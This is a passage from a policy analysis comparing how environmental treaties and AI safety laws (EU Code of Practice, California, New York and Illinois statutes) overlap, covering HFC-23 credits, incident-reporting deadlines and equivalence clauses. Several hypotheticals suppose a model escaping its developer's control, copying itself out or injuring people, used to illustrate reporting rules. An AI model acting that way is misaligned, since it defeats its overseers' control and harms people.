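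Some of this is a disagreement about facts. Virkkunen argues that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, rather than ranking safety above innovation. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", so he denies that there is much to protect people from. Evidence that either is wrong could in principle narrow the gap, which it could not do if they simply valued different things. Commercial interests are also clearly involved. Most of the developers covered by the strictest European rules are American, so the EU would gain much of the protection while American companies paid most of the cost.

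The clearest resemblance to the WTO is the possible chilling of European rules. Uuk cites New York Times reporting that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so could hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Fears about competitiveness had also slowed the AI Act's implementation, and the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. But the cause is different. Trade obligations chilled environmental talks because governments had accepted them and felt bound by them. European officials are reacting to tariff threats and the fear of falling behind, and many of them would worry about competitiveness even without pressure from Washington.

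A government can reconcile two legal obligations by careful drafting, but no wording in the AI Act would protect the EU from a tariff that a president imposes for political reasons. If a country formally complained to the WTO that the Act is an unnecessary barrier to trade, the conflict would be much more like the environmental ones, and the EU could defend its rules to judges as a safeguard.

### Security policy against safety policy

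Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

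Much of this dispute is about authority. The Pentagon can fairly say that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. That objection would no longer apply if Congress banned the same uses. Anthropic can fairly answer that a company may choose what it sells and on what terms, and that the government could have bought from someone else. Commercial interest explains little of the company's conduct, since dropping the conditions would have been an easier way to keep the customer.

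The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a real clash of aims, because that ability counts as a protection under safety frameworks. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after release needs to be able to change the model or restrict its use, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to keep reducing risks throughout a model's life. A military buyer worries that the same control would let a supplier weaken or withdraw a system during an operation. As with the refused fish, one side sees a danger in what the other considers a safeguard. This is the AI case that best fits the prediction that frameworks from different policy fields will mostly clash, although the two parties did not belong to a common body and the pressure came through procurement.

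The harm to safety policy is so far uncertain. Anthropic kept its conditions, so the designation made a safety restriction more expensive to keep but did not remove it. Other developers may have concluded that such restrictions are expensive, but that effect would be as hard to document as a treaty clause that nobody proposed.

The government's export directive of 12 June 2026 is a different kind of conflict. According to CSIS, it blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April because it could find and exploit software flaws, and had launched Fable for general use three days before the directive. CSIS's account ends in June, and it is unclear whether the directive still applied in December.

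Here the aims largely overlap. The directive was meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreign adversaries, and the state laws and the Code of Practice also cover cyberattacks. Officials had become more worried about safety after Mythos appeared, and the White House considered mandatory government review of models before release, though it settled for a voluntary scheme in June. The conflict arises because the directive restricts access by citizenship, which does not distinguish a hostile hacker from a British safety researcher or a foreign engineer on a developer's own safety team. The rule could also exclude the independent European evaluators whom a signatory of the Code might hire.

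An outright contradiction with European law is less likely than it seems, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that developers offer in the EU. A developer that cannot serve Europeans would have to withdraw its model from the EU, which would end most of its duties there. That would remove the legal conflict, but the AI Office would lose oversight of a model that attackers could still use against European computers.

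## Side effects of complying with one framework on another

When a developer withdraws a model from Europe to obey an American order, it changes what European safety rules achieve, even though no European official has decided anything. This is behavioural interaction, the mechanism behind about half of the environmental cases that Oberthür and Gehring collected. The officials in charge of the affected rules may not notice it until the rules' results change.

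### What the ozone treaties did to the climate

The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs also slowed global warming. In their 2010 ozone assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated that the phase-out was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly five times the yearly cut that the Kyoto Protocol required. The estimate compares actual emissions with those expected if CFC use had kept growing. Its exact size depends on how much growth is assumed, but the ozone treaty probably did more for the climate in those years than the Kyoto targets did.

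The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs can warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFC emissions, but members of the Montreal Protocol did not act on the gases' growing use until October 2016, when they met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by the late 2040s. The Kigali Amendment came 29 years after governments signed the original protocol, and it extended an ozone treaty to gases that do no significant harm to the ozone layer.

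Gehring and Oberthür expected behavioural interaction to cause harm when two institutions have different aims. The ozone and climate treaties had different aims, but the CFC phase-out greatly helped the climate, while the switch to HFCs hurt it. So predicting a side effect requires knowing what companies will do instead of what a rule discourages, as well as the aims of the two frameworks.

### How climate credits rewarded an ozone-depleting gas

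Climate rules also had a side effect on the ozone treaty, involving HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for non-stick plastics. HCFC-22 depletes ozone much less than CFCs do, so the Montreal Protocol's members accepted it as a temporary replacement and gave developing countries until 2040 to phase out most uses. Making it creates a waste product, HFC-23, which does not harm ozone but is an extremely potent greenhouse gas. Factories in developing countries usually vented the HFC-23 because it is not toxic and has hardly any buyers.

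Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave these factories a reason to burn HFC-23. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005) calculated what a factory could earn if it produced HFC-23 equal to 2.9 percent of its HCFC-22 output, about the rate at the first two factories that applied.

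| For each tonne of HCFC-22 | Credits at $5 | Credits at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 29 kg | 29 kg |
| Equivalent in carbon dioxide (29 kg × 11,700) | About 339 tonnes | About 339 tonnes |
| Credits, on UNFCCC's slightly lower figure | 335 | 335 |
| Income from credits | $1,675 | $3,350 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23, at $6 per kg | $175 | $175 |
| Income from credits after that cost | $1,500 | $3,175 |
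| Income from selling the HCFC-22 | $1,000 to $2,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 |

At the higher credit price, a factory could have made HCFC-22, given it away and still earned a profit. This assumes that the factory kept all the credits. Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005), in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*, allowed for the share that went to others and varied the remaining assumptions. They estimated the profit at between $0.30 and $5.00 per kilogram of HCFC-22, with a middle estimate of $1.80, slightly more than the gas sold for.

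Factories might make more HCFC-22 than their customers wanted, or let more of it turn into waste. Cheap HCFC-22 might also discourage buyers from switching to refrigerants that don't deplete the ozone layer, such as ammonia. Schneider and colleagues thought the second risk depended on whether new factories could earn credits. In a growing market, the price has to cover the full cost of building and running a new factory, so credits for new factories would lower it. If only old factories could earn credits, the main effect would be to increase their owners' profits.

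### How the credit rules changed

The CDM's executive board excluded new factories in December 2004, two months before it registered the first two HFC-23 projects. It also limited the credits for each existing factory. A factory could base its claim on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its best recent year up to 2004, and on a waste rate no higher than its lowest recent rate or 3 percent, whichever was lower.

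These limits had weaknesses. Factory managers had known about the scheme since 2003, so they had a year or more to raise their output or their waste before the board fixed the limits. Below the limits, every extra tonne still earned money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported the findings of a formal request to revise the rules (EIA 2010). According to the request, two factories had produced waste at a lower rate when they could not earn credits than when they could. At several factories, yearly HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits. EIA was campaigning against the credits, but the request used data that the factories themselves had submitted to the CDM. Calel reviewed a later academic study of the same question by Lambert Schneider and found its evidence that the safeguards had failed "compelling".

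By April 2011, 19 factories had received 277 million credits, or 48 percent of all the credits the CDM had issued, according to UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011). Two months later, the EU banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market, starting in 2013. One reason given in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) is that the credits stimulated HCFC-22 production and so undermined the Montreal Protocol. EU governments were also paying into a Montreal Protocol fund to end that production while Europeans financed it by buying the credits.

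The CDM's board revised its rules in November 2011 and cut the permitted credits by two-thirds, according to EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. EIA objected that the incentive remained, and the arithmetic supports this objection. The new rules assumed a waste rate of only 1 percent, which would give a factory 117 credits per tonne of HCFC-22. At $10 per credit, the factory would still have earned about $1,000 per tonne after costs, as much as some factories got for the HCFC-22 itself. The Kigali Amendment later required countries to have HFC-23 destroyed as far as practicable, which removes the need to pay for its destruction with credits.

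Critics may have exaggerated the harm. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) studied 12 factories that accounted for about 84 percent of the expected emissions. They agreed that the factories had received some credits they did not deserve. But the factories also destroyed a lot of HFC-23 without credit, because the limits stayed fixed while production would probably have grown. They concluded that the two errors nearly cancelled out. This result depends on how much HFC-23 the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

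This largely answers the complaint that the credits were bad for the climate, but not the complaint about ozone. Any extra HCFC-22 that a factory made to earn credits still damaged the ozone layer, even if the carbon accounts balanced.

Researchers could study the side effects of environmental agreements because factories had to report their output and waste every year. AI developers publish no comparable record of how they respond to each law, so most claims about how complying with one AI framework affects another rest on arguments about incentives.

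### One safety document for several authorities

An AI developer can satisfy several authorities most simply by writing one safety framework for all of them. California and New York make this easy. Gluck found that both require the framework to be reviewed at least once a year, and both let developers include the required report on a new model in a longer document that they would publish anyway. Some duties will remain separate. For instance, New York requires large developers to register their owners and contacts and to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

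The effect of Europe's rules on what developers publish in California is less clear, because signatories of the Code of Practice send their framework to the AI Office and need not publish all of it. A developer could publish the European version in California or write a shorter one for the public.

California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes there. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the staff of AI companies, the Code requires signatories to set a security goal that covers at least non-government outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. California only asks developers to describe their security practices. But if a developer included its European goal in its Californian framework, California could fine it for failing to carry out the security measures it promised.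 The European rule would then make the Californian one stricter without any contact between the two authorities.

Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, could help California in a similar way. Large developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). If a developer uses the same framework in both states, California's Attorney General could learn from the Illinois audit that the developer has broken a promise.

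Companies have so far responded in different ways. In December 2025 Anthropic published a single compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its public framework in September 2025, two months after the Code had listed it among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework that April, but took on a duty to assess the closely related risk of harmful manipulation when it signed the Code.

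These documents show that one company has written a common compliance document, but not that this improved safety under any of the laws. Google may also have had its own reasons to add manipulation to its framework, as its researchers had studied the subject before the Code existed. The AI Office is best placed to find out more, because it could compare the frameworks it receives with those the same companies publish. Outside researchers can look in public frameworks for passages that only the European rules call for, and check whether companies that did not sign the Code have added them too.

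### Different deadlines for the same incident

Developers have several deadlines for reporting incidents. The European deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice and depend on the type of harm, while the states mostly use one deadline for every "critical safety incident".

| Authority | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
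| European AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| European AI Office | A death | 10 days |
| European AI Office | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |

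Which authority has the strictest rule depends on the incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down hospital computers in Europe and the United States, injuring a patient but leaving nobody else in immediate danger. The developer would have two days to tell the AI Office, three to tell New York and 15 to tell California. If the escaped model instead killed someone without disrupting any infrastructure, New York's three-day deadline would come before the Code's ten-day deadline.

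Developers may follow the shortest incident-reporting deadline everywhere, partly because one report is easier to write than two. Waiting would also be risky, because New York's regulator may pass incident reports on to other government bodies. California's officials could then learn of an incident from New York before the developer had told them.

But a company's lawyers might prefer to report separately, because early reports often contain mistakes and the company may not want to give a second authority a statement it later has to correct. The reporting deadlines also start running at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The European reports are also more demanding. They must analyse the root cause, with an update at least every four weeks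 until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company could therefore send a short notice to every authority at once and write the longer reports only for Europe.

Faster reporting would help California's officials respond sooner, but it could also delay containment if engineers have to spend the first three days of an incident explaining it to lawyers.

Nobody has evidence yet on how the 72-hour rule affects reports in California, because New York's and Illinois's laws are not in force. Europe's and California's rules already overlap, but little about the reports is public. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The request suggests that the Commission lacked some information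 it wanted, but does not show whether the companies had missed a deadline or told California more.

If companies suddenly start reporting incidents faster in California after 1 January 2027, the likely cause is the 72-hour deadline that takes effect that day in New York and Illinois. Because both states start on the same day with the same deadline, the change would not show which state's law caused it. The yearly public report from California's Office of Emergency Services will not be enough to detect the change unless it includes reporting times, because the office must combine the incidents and remove the companies' names.

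### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

As more states enforce safety frameworks, developers will be more tempted to avoid fines by writing vaguer ones. Once the California, New York and Illinois laws all apply in full, a developer that breaks a promise in a framework it uses nationwide could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for later violations.

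The HFC-23 limits, which the CDM's board based on each factory's past production, had a similar problem. AI developers have even more control over their standard than the factories had over those limits, because developers write the standard themselves and can revise it later.

If fear of fines had weakened company frameworks, most of the weakening should have come after California's legislators decided to make those frameworks enforceable. Several notable changes to the frameworks in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of this.

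| Date | Change | Direction | Status of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and says it may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weaker | Not yet passed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the set of insiders that its security measures must stop | Weaker | Not yet passed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Stronger | Signed a week later |
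| December 2025 | Anthropic separates its compliance framework from its voluntary policy | Unclear | Signed, not yet in force |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what rivals do | Weaker | In force |

The timing gives little support to the theory that fear of fines led companies to weaken their frameworks. Two of the three clear examples came before SB 53 passed. Only Anthropic's February 2026 change came afterwards, and it is doubtful that fear of fines explains it. The company had already moved its legal commitments to a different document, and it said that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Companies have an obvious reason not to admit to avoiding fines, but competition explains all three changes at least as well.

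Anthropic's decision to separate the two documents is better evidence for the theory. It lets the company make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy while keeping them out of the framework that California enforces. A more innocent explanation is that SB 53 requires developers to cover a fixed list of topics, and a document written for regulators does this more clearly. California's courts might also reject the separation and treat a published policy for managing catastrophic risk as part of the developer's framework, whatever the developer calls it.

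European rules may limit the damage if companies begin to promise less. A signatory of the Code cannot drop its security goal or its duty to use outside evaluators by rewriting its policy, although the Code allows some exceptions.

Five changes at three companies are too few to settle the question. Researchers could test it better by collecting every dated version of every company's framework and having readers count the specific promises in each, without knowing which versions came after the law. The researchers could then compare large developers with those whose annual revenue is below $500 million, which California does not fine for breaking their frameworks. If only the large developers' frameworks became vaguer after September 2025, enforcement would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because there are few frontier developers and the smaller ones may expect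 to cross the revenue threshold soon.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

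Other companies have published similar provisions. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguards protect people much less when a similar model is available without them. A criminal who cannot get help with a cyberattack from the protected model will use the other one. The careful company then loses customers and influence while adding little safety.

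But several companies can use this argument one after another. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and each later one adds half a percentage point. The second, third, fourth and fifth companies can each truthfully say that their own contribution is small, but together they would raise the chance from 3 percent to 5 percent. Restoring the safeguards would also become harder, because each company could point to the others as a reason to wait.

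OpenAI's conditions, especially the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, should slow such a chain. But for most of these conditions, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. SB 53 doesn't solve the problem, because a company that uses an exception in its own framework is still following that framework.

The clauses are documented, but the chain reaction is still hypothetical. The closest case is Anthropic's change of February 2026, when the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping an earlier promise. However, it was responding to competition in general and did not blame one rival's missing safeguard. Stronger evidence would be a company announcing that it had relaxed a particular protection because of a particular rival's release, and another company then citing the first. OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment, so outsiders should be able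 to see the first step. They may miss the second if the next company has made no such promise.

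## Clauses that decide which rule applies

Governments plan for what others may do, as OpenAI does in its clause about rivals. They write clauses into treaties and laws that settle which rule applies where two overlap. If two treaties have no such clause, lawyers fall back on two old principles: later rules prevail over earlier ones, and specific rules over general ones.

### Why the default rules often fail

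The principle that later rules override earlier ones is in Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. When the same countries have joined two treaties on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one. If one country has joined both and another has joined only one, the treaty they share governs relations between them. The convention does not include the principle that specific rules override general ones, but international courts commonly use it.

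Suppose Vietnam, which belongs to both the WTO and the Cartagena Protocol, bans imports of a genetically modified maize seed as a precaution and does not seek further evidence. The protocol allows this, but the WTO's SPS Agreement does not. Which rule is later depends on the date used. Governments adopted the protocol six years after the SPS Agreement, but Vietnam joined the protocol before it joined the WTO in 2007. Lawyers usually go by the date of adoption, though Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not specify this.

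The answer also depends on which country exports the seed. Brazil belongs to both treaties, so Vietnam could argue that the protocol prevails. The United States has never joined the protocol, so only WTO rules apply between it and Vietnam. Vietnam might therefore be allowed to refuse Brazilian seed but have to admit identical American seed. Treating the two differently would break the WTO's rule that members treat all their trading partners equally.

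Asking which treaty is more specific does not settle which rule applies either. The protocol covers many aspects of safety but only for modified organisms, while the SPS Agreement covers all kinds of food, plants and animals but only health-related trade measures. An environmental lawyer can reasonably call the protocol more specific, and a trade lawyer can say the same of the SPS Agreement.

In 2006, a study group of the UN's International Law Commission, led by Martti Koskenniemi, similarly found that the principle that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one works best within the same regime, such as between a protocol and its amendment. Between treaties of different regimes, the later treaty is not presumed to prevail, and whether date or specificity should count more depends on the context. The default rules are therefore weakest for conflicts between policy fields, where Oberthür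 and Gehring found most of the disruption.

### What treaty makers write instead

A priority clause specifies which treaty prevails when two conflict. The biodiversity convention leaves its members' duties under existing agreements intact, except where carrying them out would cause "a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". This exception may be hard to enforce, because the convention does not specify who decides whether damage is serious, and members need not accept binding rulings on their disputes.

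Arbitrators have considered a priority clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement. In it, Canada, Mexico and the United States agreed that trade obligations in certain environmental treaties would "prevail to the extent of the inconsistency". If a country could meet such an obligation in several equally effective ways, it had to choose the one least inconsistent with the trade agreement. In 1995 Canada banned exports of waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and S.D. Myers, an American waste company, claimed compensation. Canada cited the Basel Convention in its defence, but lost in 2000. The priority clause would have covered Basel only once all three countries had joined it, and the United States never did. The arbitrators added that even if the clause had applied, Canada would have had to look for a measure that interfered less with trade.

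A "without prejudice" clause in a new treaty protects an existing one. For example, a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks provides that "nothing in this Agreement shall prejudice" countries' rights and duties under the law of the sea convention. This works well because the fish stocks agreement exists to carry out part of that convention. If two treaties have different aims, the same wording gives the older one priority before any dispute has arisen.

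Negotiators can also divide the subject between agreements. The climate convention's main duties cover greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", which left CFCs to the ozone treaties. This caused a problem in 2016, when governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to control HFCs under the Montreal Protocol as well. Read literally, the convention's wording would have released countries from their climate duties on HFCs, so governments included an article in the amendment stating that they did not intend this.

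In the Cartagena Protocol talks, exporters of genetically modified crops wanted to preserve their WTO rights, and the EU did not want the protocol to rank below WTO law. Negotiators put both positions in the preamble. One paragraph states that the protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, and the next adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". The compromise helped them finish the protocol but left open which agreement takes priority, and the 2006 WTO ruling on genetically modified crops did not settle it.

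The 2023 high seas treaty protects wildlife in waters outside any country's jurisdiction, where separate bodies already regulate fishing, shipping and mining. Governments must apply the treaty in a way that "does not undermine" those bodies. The lawyer Zoe Scanlon pointed out during the negotiations that this phrase could be read in more than one way. On a narrow reading, members must not make a fisheries body's rules less effective, but they could still close an area to protect its fish. On a broad reading, they must stay out of everything the fisheries body has authority over, even if that body has done nothing. The final treaty lets members create protected areas, but where a measure falls within another body's powers, they can recommend it to that body. The treaty took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how governments will use the phrase.

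Most research on conflict clauses examines their wording and a few disputes, so it is hard to tell how often a clause changes what governments do. Rüdiger Wolfrum and Nele Matz thought that treaty law could resolve only some conflicts and that treaty bodies also needed to cooperate. The International Law Commission's study group advised governments to make the clauses clear, aim them at specific provisions and, where appropriate, connect them to a way of settling disputes. It also warned that a clause cannot take rights away from countries outside the treaty. The Cartagena preamble follows little of this advice, probably because one side would have had to give up too much to accept a clearer text.

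Some environmental treaties instead accept another rule if it is good enough. The Basel Convention generally bans trade in hazardous waste with non-members, but allows it under a separate agreement whose terms are "not less environmentally sound". This lets the United States, a non-member, trade waste with Basel members. The high seas treaty excuses an activity from an environmental impact assessment if an equivalent one already exists. In both cases, governments that want to use the exception largely judge for themselves whether they qualify.

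### How the state equivalence clauses work

California, New York and Illinois have also written equivalence clauses, which let a developer satisfy state law by complying with a federal rule. Unlike the Basel and high seas clauses, these have a state agency decide which rules are good enough.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can use to meet California's incident reporting duties. The federal rule's reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the federal rule, meeting that rule counts as meeting California's reporting duties, and breaking it violates California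 law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

New York's clause, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* restates it, is almost the same. The important addition is that a developer using the federal route must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. The Illinois General Assembly changed the clause more than New York did.

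| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates a federal rule | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General |
| Whether it has to | No | No | Yes, if a rule qualifies |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, handling of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
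| Which state duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Duties under the whole act |
| Copy of incident reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

Illinois's clause covers more duties, but its conditions are much harder for a federal rule to meet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires the federal rule to include third-party audits. A federal law with excellent incident reporting but no audits would therefore not replace any of Illinois's requirements, even those for incident reporting.

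The scope of the Illinois clause is also unclear. A developer that follows a designated rule complies with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Read broadly, "this Act" could include the whistleblower protections and the duty to register with the state, although the federal rule need not cover either. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as replacing only the state duties that correspond to federal ones. That reading seems more sensible, but the agency could avoid a dispute by listing the duties a rule replaces when it designates the rule.

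All three states accept federal guidance as well as law, so a clause could be another way for a voluntary federal document to gain legal force, though only against developers that choose it. Suppose a federal agency advises developers to report serious incidents within two days. Nobody has to follow the advice, but if California designates it and a developer opts in, the developer violates state law by ignoring it.

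### Whether any federal rule qualifies yet

No state appears to have designated a federal rule by December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (1 September 2026) still discussed designation as something for the future and noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Only California's clause is in force so far. When the law firm Davis Polk described New York's act, the state had not named the office that would approve federal alternatives.

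State agencies also have few federal rules to designate as equivalent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several federal agencies a more active role in dealing with AI risks, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training computation brings a model into its voluntary scheme. If the director's threshold differed from the states' 10²⁶ operations, a state agency would have to decide whether a rule covering different models can be equivalent. Guidance from the scheme might qualify in California or New York if it set standards for reporting incidents, but it could not qualify in Illinois unless it also required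 audits.

### One incident under three state laws

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027 that one of its models escaped its control and started machinery in a data centre, injuring a technician. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule for imminent risks does not apply. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by 16 March. Illinois requires reports to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General, so the developer must report to four authorities in total.

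Now suppose Congress has passed a law requiring developers to report the incidents covered by the state laws to a federal agency within 48 hours. The federal law does not require audits or displace state law. California and New York designate it, Illinois cannot, and the developer opts in wherever possible. The last column of the table shows what would change if the federal law required suitable audits and Illinois designated it too.

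| Who receives a report | No federal rule | Designated in California and New York | Designated in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | No report | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| New York | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Copy of the federal report | Copy of the federal report |
| Illinois's two authorities | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. | No separate report |
| California | 16 March | No separate report | No separate report |
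| Number of recipients | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If no state had designated the federal law, the developer would have had to report to five authorities. Designation in California and New York saves it one short report, a small benefit for such complex clauses. Illinois's clause could save it more, because two audits cost far more than two reports, but a federal law is less likely to satisfy that clause than the others.

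California could lose more than the developer gains. The developer would no longer have to report the incident to the state, so California would depend on the federal agency or New York to pass on the report. If neither did, California's yearly summary of incidents would omit it, and the state's Attorney General might never learn of a violation. New York avoids this problem by requiring a copy, which takes the developer almost no effort to send.

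The developer also takes a risk by opting in. Suppose it sends all its reports at eight on Thursday morning. That would meet every state's own deadline but miss the federal one by 23 hours. Because the developer chose the federal route, it would also have violated California and New York law, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state on top of any federal penalty. Without its declarations, it would have broken only federal law.

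A developer might try to escape the shorter federal deadline by withdrawing its declaration. California and New York both allow this, and neither clause sets a notice period. On Tuesday evening, a developer that expected to miss the federal deadline could tell California that it was returning to the state's 15-day rule. It would still have to meet a deadline set by Congress, but if the designated rule were only guidance, it could escape the shorter deadline altogether. The agencies should try to prevent this in their regulations, for instance by applying a withdrawal only to later incidents.

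With so little to gain, developers may seldom use the clauses for incident reports. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law displaces the state laws by implication. It is harder to accuse a state of obstructing a federal rule that it already accepts as equivalent to its own. KPMG considers it unclear how much this would protect the states. It would not help against an explicit override like the ones in the House draft covered by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the Senate draft covered by Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

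### Whether such clauses could link American and European rules

Only federal rules qualify under the three state clauses. California's office cannot designate the EU's Code of Practice, or even New York's stricter reporting rule, unless the legislature changes the law.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, shows what a European route might look like. As introduced, the bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. But the bill would not require any Illinois agency to check whether those requirements were strict enough, and the protection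 would not depend on whether the developer then followed them.

If California allowed its office to consider the Code, the Code's deadlines would be short enough, since none is longer than California's own. In New York, the Code's ten days for reporting a death would be too long. The definition of an incident would also cause problems. California's duty to report a dangerously deceptive model applies even if nobody is hurt, but the European categories mostly depend on harm or a security breach, so they might not cover some of these cases. California could solve this by accepting European reports only for incidents that both sets of rules cover.

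It would be much harder for the Commission to recognize California's rules. They are so much narrower than the AI Act that calling them equivalent would mean giving up much of what the Act requires. Mutual recognition of whole frameworks, in which each authority accepts compliance with the other's rules, therefore looks unlikely. A one-way arrangement, in which a state accepts compliance with the AI Act, is more realistic.

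A US state can link its rules to foreign ones without a treaty. Since 2014, for example, companies in California and Quebec have been able to use each other's carbon permits. Before the markets could be linked, California's governor had to find that Quebec's programme was at least as strict as California's and that California could still enforce its own law. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing among other things that the link was an unconstitutional agreement with a foreign government, and a federal court rejected its claims in 2020. A state that recognised the EU's Code would probably face a similar challenge, but it could cite that ruling in its defence.

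Someone also has to judge equivalence, and a judgement by one side's officials may not last. The EU's data protection law lets the Commission decide that another country protects personal data adequately, which makes it easier for companies to send data there. The EU's highest court struck down two such decisions about the United States, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. Companies that had relied on them suddenly had to find another legal basis for their transfers. Court review protects people from officials who approve a weak rule for diplomatic reasons, but it makes recognition less dependable for companies. For AI, the best judge is probably the agency that enforces the law that would give way, as long as it publishes its reasons and the courts can review them.

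Authorities could start by recognising each other's evidence. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, while each kept its own rules on medicines. Even this was slow, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all EU countries until 2019. The AI Act already lets assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU check high-risk AI systems, if those bodies meet European requirements or an equivalent standard. A similar arrangement for frontier models might let the AI Office use an Illinois audit report as evidence that a developer followed its framework. But an audit of compliance could not replace the Code's outside evaluations of the model.

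### Preventing a drift to the weakest rule

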